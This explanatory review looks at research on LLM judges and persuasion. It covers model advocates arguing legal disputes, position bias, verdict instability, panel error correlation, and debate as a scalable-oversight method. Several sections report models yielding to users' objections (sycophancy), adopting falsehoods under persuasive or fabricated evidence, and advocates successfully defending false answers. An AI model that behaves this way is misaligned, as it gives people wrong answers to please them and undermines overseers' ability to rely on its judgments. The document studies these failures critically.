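Chance also inflates the scores for individual countries more than the combined score. Each country accounts for about 200 trials, or some 33 for each pair of advocates, so the expected score from luck alone is about 0.07. Claude Haiku's 0.079 for Ireland is close to what a judge that ignored the advocates would get. Gemini 3 Pro, with more reasoning, scored 0.192, 0.113 and 0.105 in the three countries, an average of 0.135 when weighted by the number of trials, but it scored 0.110 on the same trials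 taken together. An advocate's lead in one country can cancel its deficit in another when the trials are combined, but the formula counts both when the countries are scored separately.

There were only five cases from each country, so the choice of cases may explain the pattern. If the judges had stronger views on two or three of the Irish disputes, the advocates would have had less influence there, even if knowledge of Irish law played no part. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many more cases from each country, preferably matched by subject and by how closely the courts divided.

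### The number and type of arguments

Suttle and Lillis also looked for features of the submissions that were associated with winning. They sorted arguments into four types, based on work by the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. In the builder's dispute, an advocate could make a *text* argument by stressing the words "in writing" in clause 8, or a *purpose* argument by saying that the clause exists to prevent quarrels over what was agreed. The advocate could also make a *systemic* argument by appealing to the rest of the contract or to general legal principles, or a *precedent* argument by citing an earlier decision.

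Even this simple scheme was hard to apply. Two research assistants labelled the first, last and main argument in 50 submissions and reached only moderate agreement. Their counts of the arguments in each submission matched for just one of the 50, because one assistant divided the text more finely. Suttle chose between their labels to create a reference set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled all 1,200 submissions. Its labels matched the reference set for 70% of first arguments, 60% of last arguments and 50% of main arguments. Many of the mismatches were reasonable alternatives, but the labels are still only approximate.

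Claude made the most arguments, averaging 4.3 per submission, but GPT-5.1 was more persuasive with an average of 3.8. Whether making more arguments helped depended on the judge. All four Qwen3 configurations and one of GPT-5 nano significantly favoured the side with more arguments, while both configurations of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1 favoured the side with fewer. The win rate for the side with more arguments ranged from 43% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to 59% with Qwen3 8B. Mixing different types of argument had a very small effect that was significant for only three configurations.

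The type of main argument was more clearly associated with the verdict. Across all judges, submissions that argued mainly from purpose had about 35% lower odds of winning than those that argued mainly from text. GPT-4o, the least successful advocate, made purpose its main argument in 66% of submissions, while GPT-5.1 did so in 36%. Submissions that opened with a precedent had about 25% higher odds of winning overall, but lower odds when Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 was the judge.

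Suttle and Lillis warn that a weak position may explain both why GPT-4o appeals to purpose rather than text and why it loses. A lawyer with a helpful clause will quote it, while a lawyer without one has to argue from what the text was meant to achieve. Similarly, a party with a binding precedent is already in a strong position.

That explanation can't account for the whole difference between the advocates, because random assignment gave them equally good positions on average. GPT-5.1 found arguments from text for parties for whom GPT-4o had argued from purpose. But GPT-5.1 may also be better in other ways, and its preference for text may not have helped at all. A stronger analysis would compare submissions for the same party in the same case, much as Hu and colleagues compared sentences within the same judgment. An experiment would be better still, with the same advocate told to base one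 submission on text and another on purpose.

### What two law graduates thought

If judge models favor good legal argument, lawyers should prefer the same submissions. Two law graduates each read 180 pairs of submissions. Both submissions in a pair argued for the same party in the same case but came from different advocates. The graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge.

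They agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, compares that with the agreement expected if each had chosen at random at their own overall rates:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.556 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) ≈ 0.12

The reported agreement is 0.116, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 90 pairs, and would agree on 100 or more often enough that luck can't be ruled out. The next table shows how often each graduate preferred each advocate, out of 90 comparisons.

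| Advocate model | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the judge models did, though its lead was significant for only one graduate. Neither ranked GPT-4o last; the first put Gemini last and the second put Claude there. Suttle and Lillis infer that the judge models respond to at least some features that the graduates did not consider important.

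The inference is plausible, but the two graduates hardly agree with each other, so their judgments are a poor standard for assessing the models. Each percentage also has a margin of error of about 10 points, so GPT-4o may still be slightly weaker than the other advocates. The graduates compared two submissions for the same party and predicted their effect on someone else, while the models read opposing submissions and decided the case. A model could judge GPT-4o's submission competent and still decide against its client after reading GPT-5.1's reply.

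The graduates also can't stand in for a court. Nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, and Suttle acknowledges that the models may be more or less persuadable than human judges are. He is less cautious in a Legal Futures press report, *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, where he says it is undesirable for the quality of the advocate to affect the outcome "to this extent". That is a defensible view of how courts ought to work. The experiment measures the size of the effect, but it can't show that the effect is worse than what litigants face now, or how much of it is due to better legal points.

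### Why content and form have no measured shares

Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some part, but say they cannot tell how large. Their advocates differed in both content and form, and none of the tests changed one while keeping the other fixed. Matched rewrites could separate the two. A researcher would extract the points from a GPT-5.1 submission and have GPT-4o write them up, then do the reverse.

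Suppose that GPT-5.1 wins 73% of trials against GPT-4o, 23 percentage points more than in an even contest. If GPT-5.1's arguments in GPT-4o's prose won 65%, and GPT-4o's arguments in GPT-5.1's prose won 58%, the gains would be 15 points from content and 8 from form, which add up to 23. But if these two hybrids won only 57% and 54%, the separate gains would total 11 points. The other 12 would appear only when GPT-5.1's arguments and prose were combined, so there would be no single correct way to divide the full gain between content and form.

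Some of what a good advocate does is also hard to classify. GPT-5.1 may win because it leaves out a weak point that GPT-4o includes, or because it connects a rule to the decisive fact in one sentence where GPT-4o states them in separate paragraphs. A reader could call the second difference clearer writing or better reasoning. Reasoning is part of the merits, so the label would change the measured share even if every verdict stayed the same.

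The shares would probably also differ between judges. On the same cases, DeepSeek chose the informed copy of GPT-4o 68% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 56% of the time. Many of the points in the summary may not have been new to Claude, so an advocate who supplied them would have added little.

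## Reversing the order and hearing one side: judgement or guessing

GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, one of the weakest judge models that Suttle and Lillis tested, was also the least affected by which advocate argued each side. A judge can get a low persuadability score in two ways. In the builder's dispute, one judge might read clause 8 and decide for the owner whoever represents the builder. Another might be unable to tell a good submission from a bad one and guess. If the sides were assigned at random, every advocate would win about half the time before either judge.

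To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis checked whether each judge model favoured the same party throughout a case. They also reversed the order of the arguments and ran trials with only one advocate. The table gives results for eight of the 20 configurations. A judge has a clear preference in a case if one party won significantly more than half of the trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last three columns because the older model was no longer available.

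| Judge model | Persuadability | Cases with a clear preference, out of 15 | Winner changed when order reversed | Changed its answer after one opposing argument | Changed its answer when also shown its earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 13 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning | 0.110 | 12 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
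| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.170 | 12 | 22% | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 7 | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Mistral Small | 0.117 | 11 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 8 | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 8 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

### Preferences in individual cases

Each configuration decided each case about 40 times, with different advocates and submissions. A judge with its own view of a case should usually favour the same party. A judge that always favoured the party that came first would also look consistent, because the order of the parties was fixed within each case. But a judge with real views on 15 hard cases should favour the first party in some and the second in others.

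Claude Sonnet clearly preferred the first party in six cases and the second in seven, a split that position bias alone can't explain. Magistral clearly preferred the second party in eight cases and never the first, so its preferences probably depended more on position than on law.

The absence of a clear preference is harder to interpret. A party had to win about 27 of 40 trials to count as significantly favoured, so the test would usually miss a judge that chose one party 60% of the time. Qwen3 32B had a clear preference in only seven cases, but it was also one of the most persuadable judges, so it may have been following the advocates instead of guessing. GPT-5 nano had few clear preferences and responded little to the advocates, as a guessing judge would. Coin flips would produce fewer than one clear preference across 15 cases on average, though, and GPT-5 nano had more than that, so its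 choices were not purely random.

### The same arguments in the opposite order

Suttle and Lillis then reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, about 116 for each judge, with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Between 11% and 58% of the winners changed.

This flip rate does not show whether a judge favoured one position. Let R be the share of trials in which the winner changed, F the share in which the judge chose the first-listed party both times, and S the share in which it chose the second-listed party both times. If f is the proportion of all verdicts, in both orders, that went to the first-listed party, then:

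F + S = R

F − S = 2f − 1

For Mistral, R is 35% and f is also 35%, so F is about 3% and S about 32%. Nearly all of its changes came from choosing whichever party was second. For GPT-5 nano, F is 30% and S is 28%. It had almost no overall position bias, but it was the least stable judge in the experiment.

Suttle and Lillis report significant position bias in eight configurations, but their published table supports only seven. They count Gemini as biased in the text, while its p-value in the table is 0.743. Their test also misses some bias because it compares the first-listed party's share of all verdicts with 50%. When a judge picks the same party in both orders, it picks the first-listed party exactly once. Those trials give no evidence of bias in either direction and pull the share toward 50%. McNemar's test avoids this problem by leaving them out.

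The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. Claude Sonnet's verdict changed in 21 trials when the parties' order was reversed. It chose the second-listed party both times in 18 of these trials and the first-listed party both times in 3. McNemar's test on these counts gives p = 0.0015, while the published figure is 0.057. By this test, 12 of the 20 configurations show significant position bias, and six still do after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

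Some winners would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. To estimate how many, Suttle and Lillis asked the models to decide the cases without any arguments and recorded how often each gave its usual answer for a case. If that frequency is c, two runs will disagree in between 1 − c and 2c(1 − c) of cases. The lower figure applies if the unusual answers all come from a few cases that the model decides each way equally often, and the higher one if they are spread evenly across all cases.

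Claude Sonnet gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so noise alone would change 3 to 6% of its verdicts, far fewer than the 18% that changed when the order was reversed. GPT-5 nano gave its usual answer only 72% of the time, so noise alone would change 28 to 40% of its verdicts, also fewer than the 58% that changed with the order. For Gemini, noise alone would change 8 to 15% of verdicts and reversing the order changed 11%, so the order may have had no effect.

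These comparisons are rough because reading two good arguments may make a case closer and the judge's verdict noisier. A better baseline would repeat the same prompt with the same arguments. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) uses this control for judge models that compare edited images. One judge, qwen3.5, reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the order changed but on 10.5% when the researchers repeated the identical query.

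If the order has no effect, random noise will make two verdicts on the same arguments disagree at most half the time on average. Awuni and colleagues use this limit to diagnose position bias. In their study, 55.4% of all comparisons had different winners in the two orders, so noise alone is not a plausible explanation. GPT-5 nano's 58% also exceeds the limit, but that is 67 of 116 trials, which coin flips could easily produce.

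### One argument and no reply

In the one-advocate trials, the judge model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received the same material plus one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the party it had decided against. The prompt included no argument for the other side and did not mention the earlier decision.

GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its answer in 82% of these trials. The large closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1) changed theirs in 7% to 19%. Mistral and Magistral, which had seemed as steady as the large models when given arguments from two advocates, changed theirs in 75% and 86%.

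Suttle and Lillis conclude that the small models found both sides' arguments about equally convincing in the two-advocate setting, so their verdicts were partly random. They see the large models' resistance to a single argument as a sign that these models had formed their own views. The conclusion about the small models is well supported. Some of GPT-5 nano's changes must be noise, since its answers varied even without arguments, but noise would account for at most about 40%, not 82%.

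The conclusion about the large models does not explain why Claude Sonnet seems to have decided against its initial view more often when an advocate defended that view than when nobody did. Claude changed its answer only 11% of the time when GPT-5.1 argued against its initial view unopposed. Yet in its most unequal pairing, which was probably GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 73% of trials. If that advocate argued for Claude's initial view in half of the trials and won all of those, it must have won 46% of the trials in which it argued against that view. Even if it argued for Claude's initial view in 60% of trials, the figure would still be about a third.

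Claude therefore seems to have abandoned its view more often when a weaker advocate defended that view than when nobody did. One possible reason is that a capable model reading a single argument thinks of the missing reply on its own, but treats two opposing submissions as the whole debate and compares them. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the large models can form their own view, but hearing both sides makes them rely on it less.

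A low rate of change is also not good in itself, and these trials included no argument so decisive that a good judge would have to accept it.

### Why Claude gave way in conversation

Suttle and Lillis also ran the one-advocate trials as a dialogue, in which the model saw its original answer followed by a user's reply containing the opposing argument. They expected the earlier answer to anchor the model and make it less likely to change its answer. GPT-5.1's rate of change did fall, from 17% to 11% at medium reasoning and from 19% to 6% at low reasoning.

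All four Claude configurations did the opposite. Claude Sonnet's rate rose from 11% to 55% with more reasoning and from 18% to 66% with less. Claude Haiku's rose from 44% to 75% with reasoning and from 29% to 88% without it. The same argument for the same party was therefore far more persuasive when presented as a user's objection.

Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which they trace to the training that makes models helpful to users. In the dialogue, Claude could please the user by accepting the argument. With two advocates, it had no single user to agree with, which would explain why Claude Sonnet looked fairly steady there.

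The explanation is plausible, but the dialogue made two changes at once, showing the model its earlier answer and presenting the argument as a reply to it. Claude might also have taken the objection as a hint that its first answer contained a mistake, or as a request to write the case for the other side. An experimenter could test these possibilities by having the user say that opposing counsel made the argument and that the user had no view.

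*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions and, for each question, took a different answer, with reasons, from another model. They then presented that answer either as a user's follow-up or beside the model's original answer for a neutral comparison. Both versions included the original answer, so its presence can't explain the difference in results.

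Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often in conversation than in the neutral comparison. GPT-4.1 did so 36% of the time in conversation and 27% in the neutral comparison, and Llama 4 Maverick 65% and 41%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, at 38% and 46%. Kim and Khashabi did not test Claude, so their results support sycophancy as a general explanation but do not confirm it for the models that showed the largest effect.

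The wording of the objection mattered even more. Models adopted a rival answer 24% of the time on average when the follow-up neutrally asked them to assess it, but 85% of the time when the user asserted that it should be the answer. Neither version gave any reasons for the rival answer, though some models may have read the assertion as an instruction.

### Different winners for identical questions

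Models can often change their answers to hard cases when given the same prompt again, even at temperature zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models 500 legal questions drawn from split US appeals, repeating each question 20 times per model at that setting. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner.

Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These percentages depend on the number of runs, so they are not flip rates. If 19 answers favour the employer and one favours the employee, the question counts as unstable, although only 10% of pairs of answers disagree. A model with a 5% chance of giving its less common answer on each run has about a 64% chance of giving it at least once in 20 runs.

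The reasoning model o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it answered. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme infer a 96% chance that it is more stable than GPT-4o. This misreads their p-value of 0.04, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally stable.

A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis. In one case, the law allowed a restriction on commercial speech only if it was no more extensive than necessary. The models found that the restriction met this test when they upheld it and failed it when they didn't. A reader who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that another run might favour the other party.

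This makes it harder to tell judgement from guessing. The models could evidently analyse the cases, and in a hard case both conclusions may be defensible. But if the analysis supports both results equally well, chance decides which one the litigant gets. Asking repeatedly can show which answer the model gives more often, though that answer can still be wrong about the law. Yagubyan found that, on general tasks, the majority answer from 11 runs matched the majority from 50 runs 95% of the time on average.

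Comparison with the real rulings also leaves open whether the models were judging or guessing. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give margins of error of about one point, but they treat the 20 runs of each question as independent. With 500 separate questions, the margins are closer to four points, so none of the three results is clearly different from chance.

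### Stronger judges and larger panels

Stronger judge models are less sensitive to order and length. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 and MiniMax models on LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons in which one answer is known to be better. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 32% of comparisons for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12 to 15% for the MiniMax models. Verbosity bias, measured by how judges react to harmless padding, fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

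Across the eight judges, accuracy and the flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because a judge that chooses erratically makes more mistakes and changes its verdict more often. Even so, the newest MiniMax model tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

Courts deal with individual error partly by having several judges hear an appeal. The benefit depends on the judges making different mistakes. Correlated votes lose information just as repeated trials on one case do, so k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth only:

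Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated votes by the same MiniMax model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were worth about 1.3 or 1.4 independent ones. Qwen3's errors were even more alike, and five of its votes were worth barely more than one. Panels that combined different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

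Larger mixed panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would almost never all fail together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training did not remove their shared errors.

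These studies measured errors against known answers. Hard cases have no known answers, but judges can still share a leaning on them. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another 70 to 79% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the courts. Their instability was mostly specific to each model, so a panel could smooth out one model's erratic answers, but it would preserve any leaning that all its members shared.

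### Judging both orders and averaging

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Score each verdict from +2 (the first-listed argument is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for one side's argument, say the builder's, and b its preference for the first position. With the builder first, and then second:

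v₁ = q + b

v₂ = −q + b

Solving these gives q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2. Suppose the model rates the builder's argument slightly better (+1) when it comes first, but the owner's argument much better (+2) when that comes first. Then q is −0.5 and b is 1.5. The average favours the owner, although the effect of position was three times as large as the preference between the arguments.

Averaging works well for totals. If a developer compares two systems on 1,000 questions, a constant preference for the first position cancels out. Averaging assumes that b is the same in both orders, which is less likely for verdicts at the ends of the scale. It also doesn't make the judge better at the task; *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls it "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy".

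A court has to pick a winner in each case, even if a model's verdict changes when the order of the arguments is reversed. A common rule is to accept a verdict only if the model reaches it in both orders. On Suttle and Lillis's trials, this rule would leave 18% of Claude Sonnet's cases undecided and 58% of GPT-5 nano's. Someone else, preferably a human judge, would have to decide those. The remaining verdicts could still be unsound, because a judge that tossed a coin would reach the same verdict in both orders half the time.

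Recent models still have this problem when the comparison is difficult. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. In each pair, one proposal came from a published paper and the other was a copy with a small edit that introduced a flaw in the method. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one order for about 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both orders for 77.9%. These rates probably overstate the inconsistency on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders.

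Ebadian and colleagues also asked whether the models were just guessing when they were right in only one order. They used Opus 4.7 to check the reasons given for those correct choices, and by that check Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them. They conclude that these successes were mostly not guesses. If so, a model can recognise a flaw in one order and miss its importance in the other.

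However, the two proposals were almost identical, with a median of 2% of the text changed. A model that guessed and then justified its choice would naturally criticise the passage that differed, which was the flaw. In one published example, a model called a feature of the flawed proposal a "red flag" in one order and praised the same feature in the other. Reasons written after the choice are therefore weak evidence that the model understood the flaw before choosing.

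Averaging over both orders also does not remove the effect of the other cues. The barrister's name and the ferryman comparison stay with the submission, so they help the same party in either order, as does better advocacy.

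## Persuasion on questions with known answers

In a hard case, nobody can say whether an advocate who changed a judge model's verdict improved it. On a question with a known answer, researchers can count how often an argument moves a model from wrong to right and how often it does the reverse:

Helpful rate h = answers that went from wrong to right / answers that began wrong

Harmful rate m = answers that went from right to wrong / answers that began right

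If a is the accuracy before persuasion, the accuracy afterwards is:

a′ = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)h

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A persuader then argues for the right answer wherever a model was wrong, and for a wrong answer wherever it was right. Each model changes 24 answers. The first corrects 20 of its 40 wrong answers and gives up 4 of its 60 right ones, so its accuracy rises to 76%. The second corrects 12 and gives up 12, so it stays at 60%.

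The second model's helpful rate (30%) is higher than its harmful rate (20%), but its accuracy doesn't improve because it started with more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. Accuracy rises only if the ratio of the helpful rate to the harmful rate, h/m, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the starting accuracy. This threshold is 1.5 for a model that starts at 60% and 9 for one that starts at 90%.

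### Correcting a model and misleading it

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for nine models using a method called DuET-PD. Its multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, a safety test in which the right answer is the safe one. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the persuasive messages. Each message stated that another option was correct, and most gave a reason, such as evidence, an expert's endorsement or an emotional appeal. The table gives results for three of the models after three messages.

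| Model and questions | Accuracy at first | Helpful rate | Harmful rate | Accuracy after misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 56% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini, knowledge | 43% | 96% | 71% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 37% | 99% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 85% | 26% | 12% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, safety | 75% | 64% | 24% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 72% | 72% | 94% | 4% |

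GPT-4o kept 49% of its correct answers on the knowledge questions. Tan and colleagues write that it did so in only 27% of cases, but that figure is its accuracy over all the questions, including those it got wrong from the start.

They also describe a trade-off in which more capable models accept fewer corrections. Llama accepted 99% of the corrections, but it also accepted 97% of the falsehoods, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the first rate alone. On the knowledge questions, the gap was 34 points for GPT-4o and 2 points for Llama.

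Even a wide gap between the two rates doesn't prove that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because the rates come from different questions. A model tends to be less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so it may change them more readily whatever the argument. Researchers could check this by taking the questions the model first got wrong and arguing for a second wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer as often as to the right one, its helpful rate would reflect only its uncertainty.

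When the message only asserted an answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had an average helpful rate of 78% and an average harmful rate of 32%. Adding evidence raised these to 86% and 41%. The evidence helped false answers as much as true ones. The models could already tell the two apart to some extent when they had no argument to assess, and evidence did not make them better at this. Tan and colleagues, however, take such gains as a sign that stronger models can engage with the substance of an argument. The seven open models were slightly less likely to change their answers when the message included evidence than when it only asserted the answer.

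In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions. The challenges had four levels, each adding to the last: a simple contradiction, a claim to expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. Simple contradictions led the models to correct the most wrong answers, and fabricated citations led them to change the most right answers to wrong ones.

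Overall, 43.5% of responses went from wrong to right and 14.7% from right to wrong. These are shares of all responses, not of the answers that started wrong or right, so they depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with. The net benefit came almost entirely from mathematics, where 4,853 changes were improvements and 531 were not. In medicine, 1,826 were improvements and 1,719 were not. This is probably because a challenged model can redo a calculation but can't check a medical claim without a source.

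Fanous and colleagues call both kinds of change sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, rightly objects that this gives the same label to a model that yields to pressure and one that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) usefully adapts the method by fabricating support for the right answer as well as the wrong one, so any advantage for the right answer can't come from better evidence in the challenge.

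### Reasoning, padding and repetition

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one model can send this text to another as part of its argument. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another, including o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. On factual questions, they counted only cases where the model being persuaded had first answered correctly. Their persuasion rate is therefore close to a harmful rate, but it counts only switches to the wrong answer the persuader argued for.

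Persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time when they sent only their finished message and 65.8% when they added their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. The success rate was 62.3% with meaningless padding, 61.6% with random tokens, and 70.9% with a repeated statement of the conclusion. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the reasoning. Content still had some effect, because inserting another model's reasoning about the same question cut the rate to 32.4%.

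Every persuader in these trials defended a false answer, for which good reasoning is hard to find. The experiment therefore shows that padding can work as well as a bad argument, but not whether it would work as well as a good one. In addition, the correct answer was always option A and the false one always option D. Reversing them changed the rates, but the pattern across models remained.

When the persuaded models reasoned before answering, the persuasion rate fell by an average of 3.4 points if the persuader kept its reasoning private and 10.4 points if it shared that reasoning. In the experiment on graded mathematics, by contrast, asking judges to reason step by step tended to make them more susceptible to rhetoric. A prompt that told models to look for unsupported claims also reduced persuasion. But there were no trials in which the persuader was right, so the models may simply have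 become less likely to change their answers, even when they should. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can suppress useful changes of mind.

### Training a model to accept good corrections

Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They trained one version only to reject misleading messages, and another, Holistic DPO, to accept corrective ones as well. They compared both with the original model when prompted to be cautious and to accept correct information.

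| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: helpful / harmful rate | Safety: helpful / harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% / 97% | 72% / 94% |
| Cautious prompt | 99% / 95% | 87% / 81% |
| Trained only to resist | 14% / 7% | 1% / 1% |
| Trained to resist and to accept | 89% / 74% | 70% / 14% |

The version trained only to resist almost stopped listening.

The balanced training worked well on safety questions, where accuracy after misleading messages rose from 4% to 77%. On knowledge questions, the model still gave up about three quarters of its right answers. The model may have learned a general rule for recognising safe answers, which would explain the difference. Its accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion also rose, from 72% to 89%, which fits this explanation. No such rule identifies the right answer in chemistry or law, so the model has to know the subject or be able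 to check the argument. The training and test questions came from the same two collections and were paired with the same kinds of appeal, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar form of persuasion.

### Two advocates and a judge who knows less

In a debate, two advocate models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable or less informed judge decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that honesty would be the advocates' best strategy, because an opponent can expose a false claim.

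*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the advocates, not the judge, could read the story. They could quote from it, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo argued both sides.

Without help, model judges chose the correct answer from two options 48% of the time, and human judges did so 60% of the time. With a single advocate, who argued for the correct answer in half of the trials, model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. With two advocates debating, accuracy rose to 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges. A GPT-4-class model that could read the whole story scored about 92%, so debate made up for much but not all of the information the judges lacked.

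More persuasive advocates made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate when one advocate spoke alone. The second result follows partly from arithmetic. Let R be how often the judge accepts the advocate's answer when it is right, and W how often when it is wrong:

Accuracy with one advocate = 1/2 + (R − W)/2

If R is 80% and W is 60%, the judge is right 60% of the time. A more persuasive advocate might raise these to 95% and 85%, which would lower the judge's accuracy to 55%. If the advocate always won, the judge would be right 50% of the time.

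In a debate between two copies of the same model, greater skill helps both sides, so accuracy improves only if the side arguing for the right answer benefits more. Khan and colleagues made the advocates more persuasive by generating several drafts and choosing the one that a separate model preferred, without telling that model which answer was right. They found that the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as the advocates improved.

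This setup depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. The advocates were usually Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate gave higher accuracy than a single advocate on every task. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the advocates had a text that the judge couldn't see, and on those tasks judges given the text did better still without a debate. On the other tasks debate helped a little or not at all. Stronger advocates again raised accuracy, but by less than in the earlier study.

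Kenton and colleagues concede that a single advocate who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, so they also let the advocate choose its side. A judge who heard only that advocate was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Newer judges and less reliable gains

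*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as both advocates. The questions covered 100 points about little-known science and technology. The judges could see all the text the advocates saw, but they knew less or reasoned less well. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct statement from a pair.

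| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The gain for GPT-5.2 is fragile, because it amounts to 11 more right answers in about 200 debates, which covered only 100 questions, each in two orders. Judging by the percentages, 92 people took part, so their final accuracy of 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing. People improved because many began with a false belief, and the debate corrected more people than it misled.

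Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start with a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, so the debate slightly reinforced the belief it was given. The debate did more to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. However, a model may keep a false belief because the prompt told it to, rather than because it can't recognize the error.

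Judges can also mislead each other when they debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

An earlier experiment, reported in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), found a clearer failure. One copy of a model gave a true answer, a second defended a common misconception, and a third judged the debate. The five open models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they could still argue well enough to convince the judge of a falsehood, and the judge was often confident in the wrong answer.

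### When argument helps the true side

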